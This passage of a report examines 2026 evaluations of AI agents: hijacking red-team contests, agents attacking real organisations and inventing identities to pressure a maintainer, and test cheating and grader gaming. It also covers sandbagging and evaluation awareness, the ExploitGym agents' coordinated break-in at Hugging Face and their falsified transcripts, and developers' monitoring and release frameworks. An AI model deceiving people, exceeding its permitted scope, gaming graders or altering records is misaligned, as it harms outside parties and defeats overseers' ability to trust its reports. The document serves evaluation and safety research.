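After the competition, the researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A fixed test made of attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look almost immune, even though participants who could adapt their attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5.

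CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that hijacking tests have to keep changing as attackers change their methods. The organisers have since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. The same report describes a separate contest with prizes for hijacking agents in the harnesses that customers use. This second contest should give a better idea of the risk from finished products, which may have defences that the model alone does not.

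### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

The most striking evidence about how agents behave came from a capability test that AISI ran in July 2026 to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI ran seven models on the ranges, 122 times in total. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with attacks.

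AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions, across 10 runs, in which agents went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm.

Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These percentages can't be read as rates of misconduct because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and messages on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

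It is also debatable how clearly the agents were breaking a rule. OpenAI reports that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without leaving the range. AISI accepts that this probably encouraged the behaviour, but says it does not fully explain it, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

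Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had provided open internet access and removed the classifiers. The set-up partly explains the attacks, and AISI now says that evaluators should have to justify internet access each time. But nobody told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told not to. The incident shows that an agent can deceive people while pursuing an ordinary test goal. It doesn't show how often agents would do so elsewhere. AISI describes its evidence as mixed on whether these agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

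### The simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then turned the incident into a deliberate test of conduct, using a simulation in place of the real internet. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the sandbox had no internet access and that AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. AISI counted the runs in which the agent completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people will install.

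The version of GPT-6 Astra that AISI tested before release carried out forbidden supply chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. The increase could reflect a greater willingness to break the rules, greater skill, or both. The score counts only successful attacks, so a more capable model can look worse even if it tries no more often. Evaluators would also need to count attempts to separate willingness from skill.

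AISI then specified in the instructions which local systems the agent could attack and prohibited attacks on anything else. GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated internet target. This is stronger evidence than the July incident because the agent broke an explicit rule.

GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor might have said no, so some of the 29.2% may depend on that vague reply. Repeating the test with a reply that refuses permission would show how much.

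The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have detected signs of a simulation and changed its behaviour in response. A model might behave better because the scenario looks like a test, or worse because nobody appears to be at risk of harm. AISI also points out that a test based on a past incident can find only similar failures. Evaluators still lack a good way to discover kinds of misconduct that no earlier model has shown.

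OpenAI's own tests had more favourable results. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work, and better at resisting prompt injection. OpenAI has an interest in that result, but the result doesn't contradict AISI's, because a model can be more careful than its predecessor with a customer's files and less careful when its task is to break into a network. Neither result shows that GPT-6 Astra is better or worse behaved in general than GPT-5.6 Sol.

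### What changes when evaluators switch off the safeguards

In the product that customers use, OpenAI surrounds GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers, monitoring and rules about who may use its riskier abilities. AISI removed the cyber safeguards before the Zero Energy test. OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released one has stricter protections, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. Both points are true, but the test was not meant to measure the released product.

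Evaluators have good reason to test models without safeguards. If a model fails with its classifiers on, they can't tell whether it lacked the skill or a filter stopped it. The difference matters because someone may find a way past the filter after release. Testing without safeguards shows what that person would gain, and evaluators can test the safeguards separately to see how hard they are to bypass.

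Estimating the danger from an agent requires both its capability score and the strength of its safeguards. Suppose that an agent without safeguards completes an attack in 60% of runs, and that the safeguards independently stop 95% of attempts. Each attempt on the released product would then succeed 3% of the time. The 60% figure would greatly overstate the risk from one casual user, but an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have about a 78% chance (1 − 0.97⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once. In practice, the developer might ban the attacker after a few attempts, or the attacker might find a reliable way past the safeguards and succeed far more often.

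Classifiers block certain actions but don't remove the model's tendency to attempt them, so switching them off in a test of conduct changes which actions the model can complete. OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to stop the kind of attack that GPT-6 Astra carried out in the simulation, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public version would complete one. The figure is more relevant where agents run with fewer restrictions. AISI warns in its incident report that harm may come from agents in internal research or with privileged access, as well as from people who misuse public models.

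### Which dangers the common benchmarks cover

Tests like these are expensive, and few organisations can run them. The benchmarks that developers already report would be a convenient substitute if they covered the same dangers. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can assess the risks of the most powerful models.

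The researchers used an AI model to decide which of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies each question tested. They first compared its labels with experts' labels for 597 questions, and the agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to state falsehoods and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. A question could count in more than one category.

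No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own, although these capabilities are central to the risk that people lose control of an AI system. Only 5 questions concerned autonomy, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 31 concerned cyberattacks. The researchers linked 844 questions to loss of control, but 813 of those were about misalignment with human values, and most of the 813 tested knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

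However, the study covers only six benchmarks, all of them question-and-answer tests of general knowledge, reasoning, common sense, social bias or truthfulness. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they considered them less relevant to safety, and they included no agentic tests. SWE-bench and a biosecurity test from SecureBio appear in their list of benchmarks that developers use, but not in the final six. Question-and-answer tests would not be expected to measure whether an agent can copy itself to another computer, which requires action rather than recall.

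*Measurement Without Validity* wrongly cites the result as zero coverage "across the entire public benchmark corpus". Months before the study appeared, AISI had published RepliBench, a benchmark of the skills an agent would need to replicate itself. AISI has since added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of their containers, and tests of whether a model would sabotage safety research. These tests may not be good enough for the purpose.

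The number of questions is only a rough measure of coverage. The AI classifier assigned 9,502 questions to the ability to process several kinds of media, but the researchers acknowledge that most of these contained only text that referred to images or diagrams. Conversely, AISI's 12 runs of a single task with GPT-6.2 Astra were far more informative about cyberattacks than the study's 31 questions on the subject.

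The researchers are right in their more modest conclusion that public benchmarks of this kind are not enough on their own to assess the risks in the EU's code. A developer could report excellent scores on all six without having tested whether its model can break into a network, resist hijacking or stay within its instructions.

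## Agents that cheat, recognise the test or break out of it

Evaluators normally assume that an agent will try to do its task, behave the same way outside the test, and stay inside its test environment. In 2026, agents have given evaluators reason to doubt all three assumptions. A score may then reflect a flaw in the test more than the agent's skill, and in the worst case, running the test causes harm.

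### What counts as cheating

Agents often solve tasks in ways the evaluator did not expect, many of them legitimate. A security researcher looking for a flaw in a program would usually download its source code, so an agent that does the same is showing a real skill, while one that copies someone else's finished attack from the internet is not. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the centre's instructions for CVE-Bench used to forbid both by telling agents not to look up any additional information about the flaw. The new instructions allow the source code but forbid published analyses and attack code.

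Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The agent doesn't have to break a stated rule or know that it is doing anything wrong. CAISI's *Background* to the same review explains that only the evaluator's intention matters, because a score from an unintended shortcut doesn't show that the agent has the skill being tested, whatever the agent understood. Such scores also penalise models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

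The UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* uses a somewhat narrower definition. It counts actions as cheating if they fall outside the task's scope or break its rules, again without assuming that the model meant to deceive anyone. The two definitions agree on most cases but can differ when the evaluator forgot to write a rule.

Any definition of cheating still requires judgement. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, described below, OpenAI says that developers may want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it hard to distinguish cheating from legitimate problem-solving during training.

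### How often agents cheat

CAISI built an AI tool to search the records of its past evaluations and found two types of cheating. In "solution contamination", an agent gets information that gives away the answer. In "grader gaming", it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring.

| Benchmark | What the agents did | Runs that succeeded by cheating (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
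| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw | 4.8% |

The cheating rates on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are too low to change a score by more than a fraction of a percentage point. The rate on CVE-Bench could easily reverse the order of two similar models, especially if only one of them cheats. The true rates may be higher, since the tool may have missed some cases.

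AISI counted attempts instead of successes, so its figures are much higher. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in the analysis, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to get around the rules of AISI's cyber tasks, and that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases. AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing capability results. The institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, but its reviewers could only rule out cheating they were able to recognise.

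The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. AISI found no clear trend, but its sample of five models is too small to rule one out. AISI thinks the way a developer trains its model has a large influence. CAISI cites a study by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who built impossible versions of common benchmarks so that an agent could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally did so more often. The two results could both be right, because a more skilled agent is better at finding ways to cheat on an impossible task but has less need to cheat on an ordinary one.

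Evaluators sometimes create impossible tasks by accident. After AISI set up one cyber task incorrectly, the model it was testing ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR detected cheating on its suite of software tasks more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Because of the cheating, METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways.

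| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The rule for scoring cheating affects an agent's estimated time horizon. Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times, succeeding honestly four times, failing honestly three times and passing by cheating three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task therefore falls beyond the agent's 50% time horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. If this happens on many of the longest tasks, the estimate can change substantially.

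The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. Even at METR's fastest published pace of one doubling every 89 days, that is more than a year of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

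If a model cheats on a task, counting the run as a failure can underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with a skill it didn't show. Excluding such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

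Counting cheating as failure is the best default when an evaluation tests whether an agent has a certain skill. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator also has to consider whether the shortcut would exist outside the test. A real attack has no hidden answer file to read, but breaking into a network by a route the test's designers overlooked still counts as a break-in.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this plausible conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, with little support from its own test.

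### Recognising the test, and failing on purpose

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test of its conduct may behave better than it would elsewhere. In capability tests, the related worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Like poor elicitation, sandbagging makes a dangerous model look safer than it is.

Apollo Research and OpenAI found that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Awareness can therefore change a great deal between two versions of the same model, although a single run can't show that training usually has this effect. A test on an early version may be a poor guide to the version that a developer releases.

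METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's misbehaviour, including cheating and concealment, was fairly open. It argues that if OpenAI could catch this, OpenAI would probably also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. A later model that misbehaved much less could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

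This argument makes good behaviour hard to interpret, since a safer model and a more secretive one could produce the same test results. METR says outsiders can't settle the question with ordinary pre-release tests and need deep access to the developer's internal systems. It also credits OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, because penalising a model for what it writes could teach it to leave that reasoning out.

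Researchers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning, but AISI's work on cheating gives reason to doubt this method. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that counted as cheating. A model could also recognise a test without writing that it had, so a low rate of mentions isn't good evidence that the model failed to recognise the test.

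A model's mention of being tested also doesn't show that recognising the test changed its behaviour. AISI saw cases in which a model asked itself whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. To measure the effect of recognition, an evaluator would have to compare behaviour in two scenarios that differ only in how much they look like a test. Even then, the result would apply only to the clues the evaluator varied.

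Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were being evaluated and reasoned at length about how to satisfy the scorer. OpenAI calls this "metagaming", which means reasoning about the training or testing process to get a higher reward.

Sandbagging is even harder to establish, because a low score has many innocent explanations. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, 2026) describes a chemistry test in which a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, appeared to score 52% because the server had failed to process many of its tool requests. On the runs that the server handled correctly, the model scored 97%. An evaluator who knew from other tests that the model was good at such problems might have suspected it of holding back.

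Trajectories can help separate these explanations. They show when the server mishandled a tool request or when an agent stopped early for no apparent reason. But a capable model could fail deliberately by making ordinary-looking mistakes, and its trajectory would then look much like a weaker model's.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known failure of a test environment happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to write working attacks on vulnerable software, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

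Two outside accounts and two from OpenAI describe what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

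Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. They then gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Broken tasks contributed heavily to this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The usual advice to give agents plenty of time, so that the test doesn't underestimate them, therefore has a drawback when some tasks have no solution.

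Some agents read the board, concluded that the activity was unethical and left. Another hesitated to attack a real company until a different agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, which it treated as authorisation. Agents can evidently influence one another in ways that testing them one at a time would not reveal.

### What the agents were trying to do

The accounts emphasise different motives. OpenAI says a primary cause of the incident was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. In Greenblatt's summary, the most common motive for joining in the agents' reasoning was to learn about the scorer so that they could trick or tamper with it. Some wanted solutions to particular tasks, and others wanted passwords or shared computing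 resources.

OpenAI's own details support much of the METR and Redwood account. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They had read public material about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents' attack on another company, which lasted several days, could not have raised their scores.

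The two explanations probably fit different stages and different agents. There is strong evidence that the scorer was the main motive from 7 to 13 July, but the investigators had too many long records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their remit did not cover earlier events at OpenAI.

If the agents had cheated only to get answers, hiding the answers better might have been enough. Agents that try to influence the scorer need a different remedy, such as a way to report that a task is broken and stop without losing reward. OpenAI says it is now training models with graders that reward reporting and stopping in such cases. It also found that elaborate forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of them, so the habits seen in the test began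 earlier.

The message board also meant that the runs were no longer independent, because hundreds of agents shared their discoveries there. Any success they achieved this way shows what a group could do rather than what one agent could do alone.

### Warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. A week later, heavy use by the agents caused an outage in a shared internal service. OpenAI fixed the faults it had found, which also erased the message board, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents had rebuilt the board by the next day.

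Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. The failure to act seems to have been the bigger problem. By late June, staff knew that agents in a test were doing things they shouldn't, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand why the message board mattered. Better detection would not have helped much if the people who received the alert still let the test continue.

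OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed a breach. A security alert about unusual account activity the day before had prompted the investigation. AISI also discovered its live-internet incident that month through ordinary security monitoring, when it noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The evaluators in these cases did not learn of the problem from the agents' scores, which is a good reason to monitor the network as well as the model.

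### What the developers changed

OpenAI's new rules cover isolation, monitoring and the decision to stop. High-risk code now has to run in separate virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls, so a single fault should no longer let an agent out. The old sandbox's weak point was an exception that let agents install software. Other evaluators make similar exceptions. In 2025, CAISI decided to run coding tests entirely offline but to let agents in cyber tests install software and visit a few approved websites, because a total ban could make them look less capable than they are. After July, any such exception needs testing as thoroughly as the rest of the sandbox.

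OpenAI also requires automatic monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. Its monitors were not running on the ExploitGym tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is probably optimistic, because it improved the monitors after the incident had shown what behaviour they needed to catch. They might miss a different type of misconduct.

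For the most severe alerts, staff now have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In June, the test continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. The new rule would probably have stopped that run if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe, so the rule's effect depends on how the company ranks its alerts. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

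In experiments after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when OpenAI used the harness and instructions from its commercial products. Evaluators who want to measure hacking skill have to switch off the filters that block hacking, but they may be able to make tests safer by keeping the instructions to stay within the task. OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and it would need to check that the instructions don't also lower the agents' scores on legitimate work.

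OpenAI stopped using the research model, locked away its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and delayed other large training runs. OpenAI describes these delays as costly, which gives developers a commercial reason to prevent such incidents, but also to dismiss alarms as false.

Other companies have had similar problems. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR has documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents and, for the most serious ones, to investigate the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. The dispute over why the ExploitGym agents acted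 as they did shows why this is useful, because a company that fixes only the security hole may leave the cause of the misbehaviour in place.

### How reliable are the checks?

The most direct way to detect cheating is to read the trajectories, but people can't read all of them, and a small sample will often miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of runs involve cheating, the rate CAISI found on Cybench, someone who reads 100 random runs has about a 26% chance of seeing a case.

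Asking agents whether they cheated is not a reliable way to find out. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating when asked, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

Evaluators therefore use AI models to search the records. CAISI found that its AI reviewers worked better when given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI starts with reviewers that flag too much, combines the verdicts of several models, and has people check the results. Clearer task rules also reduced false alarms, since an AI reviewer can't easily judge whether an agent broke a vague rule.

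False alarms are a serious problem when cheating is rare. Suppose that agents cheat in 30 of 10,000 runs, and that a detector catches 27 of them but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag about 525 runs, of which only about 5% involve cheating. The detector can help people choose which runs to read, because it narrows 10,000 runs to about 525. But automatically marking every flagged run as a failure would wrongly fail about 500 honest runs.

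The audit by Adeniji and colleagues shows that a detector's accuracy can be misleading. They gave agents a calculator that returned a wrong result about 15% of the time and tested whether the agents checked its output. Their detector, which looked for a repeated calculation, agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 runs (83%). But the reviewer found real checking in only 6 runs, so a detector that always answered "no check" would have agreed on 75 (93%). Corrected for chance, the actual detector's agreement with the reviewer was only 0.29 (Cohen's kappa).

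The published counts imply that the detector flagged 16 runs as containing a check, but only 4 did. Most of its mistakes came from counting any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop. It also couldn't detect when an agent noticed a wrong result and silently used the right one, which Claude Opus 4.8 did in 57% of the cases that the researchers could classify.

Human judgement was also inconsistent. Two people labelled 40 other runs without seeing the detector's verdicts, and they agreed at a kappa of only 0.29. Evaluators need a definition that people can apply consistently before they can measure how often a detector is wrong.

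These results don't give an error rate for cheating detectors. Adeniji and colleagues tested simple rules they wrote themselves, on arithmetic and chemistry problems. The first reviewer also chose which runs to read and could see the automatic labels. An AI reviewer that reads the whole record might do much better. The audit does support their main recommendation, to publish each label with its evidence so that others can find mistakes like these.

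Detectors also depend on accurate transcripts. During the Hugging Face incident, agents tried to alter their own transcripts because they thought the scorer would read them. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small and easy to notice. The investigators saw no case of an agent changing the underlying record, and the agents seemed to target the automatic scorer and only rarely people. Still, evaluators can no longer assume that a transcript is accurate, and they need a second record, such as network logs, that the agent can't reach.

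Even with good access, a thorough review is expensive. The METR and Redwood investigators used about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to study one incident. AISI warns that developers' faster release schedules may leave outside evaluators too little time for such reviews.

Researchers can also look for signs of deception or test recognition in a model's internal activity, the calculations it performs as it produces each word. In principle, this could reveal recognition that the model never writes down. But researchers need examples in which they already know whether the model recognised the test. They usually judge this from the model's words or behaviour, so mistakes in those judgements can carry over into the results.

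More realistic tasks give agents fewer clues that they are being tested, but evaluators can't be sure they have removed every clue. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids this problem by looking for misconduct in the ordinary use of coding agents, where there is no test to recognise. This method should give a better picture of common faults, such as invented results, though it still needs a detector to find them. It can't replace pre-release tests for behaviour like the attack on Hugging Face, because the first case it found would already have harmed someone.

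## How developers turn test results into release decisions

The largest developers have frontier safety frameworks, documents that set out in advance what they will do if a test shows that a model is dangerous. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Some laws now make such frameworks binding, but the developers still write the thresholds and choose most of the tests. They also have to base release decisions on measurements that have all the weaknesses described so far.

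### From a named harm to a decision

A framework starts from a harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a power grid. The developer describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that harm much more likely. It then chooses tests to indicate whether a model has reached the threshold, since it can't test the attack on a real grid. It also needs to set the score that triggers action below the threshold, because a better harness or a few more weeks of training could make the model more capable than the version it tested. Finally, it decides how to respond to that score, which may mean stronger safeguards, restricted access or a halt.

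The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes two stages, assessing capabilities and assessing mitigations. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. According to the Forum, that decision depends partly on the deployment context and "the broader risk landscape". This gives the developer a great deal of discretion, even if the threshold is precise.

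METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that all three included conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate. Such policies often lack detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. More worryingly, the commitments were too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had kept its word.

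Companies have since published fuller frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* concludes that these still have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes a simulated attack in at least half of its runs. If the model fails all ten runs, its true success rate is probably below 26%, so the developer has good evidence that the model is below the threshold, at least on that network and with that harness. If it succeeds in three of the ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, so the developer can't tell whether the model is above or below the threshold.

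A rule that requires safeguards only after tests prove the danger would allow this model's release without them. A precautionary rule would require safeguards until tests prove that the model is below the threshold, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also gives the developer more reason to test, because running few tests would count against it, rather than making release more likely as it does when regulators or colleagues have to prove danger. Neither rule solves the problem of poor elicitation.

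A margin requires more evidence. If the developer acts at a success rate of 20% instead of 50%, ten failures are no longer enough, and the developer needs 14 in a row. Precaution also means some harmless models will get safeguards that slow down their users.

Anthropic followed the precautionary rule in 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company did so because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 would give dangerous help with biological weapons.

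Developers find it harder to rule out dangerous capabilities once models pass the tests for them. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, describes a test in which the model had to speed up a program. Anthropic's threshold was a 100-fold speedup, and the model achieved 427-fold with one experimental harness. Passing one such task doesn't prove that a model can do research on its own, but Anthropic could no longer use the test to show that it can't. According to the critique, the finding on autonomy then depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees and on qualitative impressions. Anthropic acknowledged being in a "gray zone" and released the model under ASL-3, without moving to the next level. A small survey of the developer's own staff is weak evidence for such a decision.

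### OpenAI's cyber levels

OpenAI's framework distinguishes "High" from "Critical" cyber capability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
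- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which the company described as a precaution. OpenAI also assessed later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. In response, and before it had finished testing, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, and arranged for government agencies and outside organisations to test it.

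The Hugging Face attack had happened only a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both events as reasons for tighter controls. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold longer and that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

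By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built another version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, a web browser component. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol here too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped from a well-protected browser when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of an operating system.

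The results involved one browser and one operating system, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI had to extrapolate. It chose the more cautious interpretation, and the evidence was strong enough to justify that. The label did not prevent a release, because OpenAI judged that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. It planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

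That decision depended on a second set of tests, which measured the safeguards and the model's conduct. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got past Astra's training, so OpenAI also relied on classifiers and account monitoring. It then used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

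Astra did much worse on AISI's simulated supply-chain test, where its rate of forbidden attacks was 29.2%, than on the ExploitGym test. The two tests used different scenarios and may have used different versions of the model. Even so, a developer that relied only on the ExploitGym test would have been too confident that Astra would stay within limits.

OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A company has good reasons to revise thresholds that predate the models they apply to, but if it does so just as its models cross them, it can also lower its standards. Outsiders will need to compare the old and new wording to check for this.

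### Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

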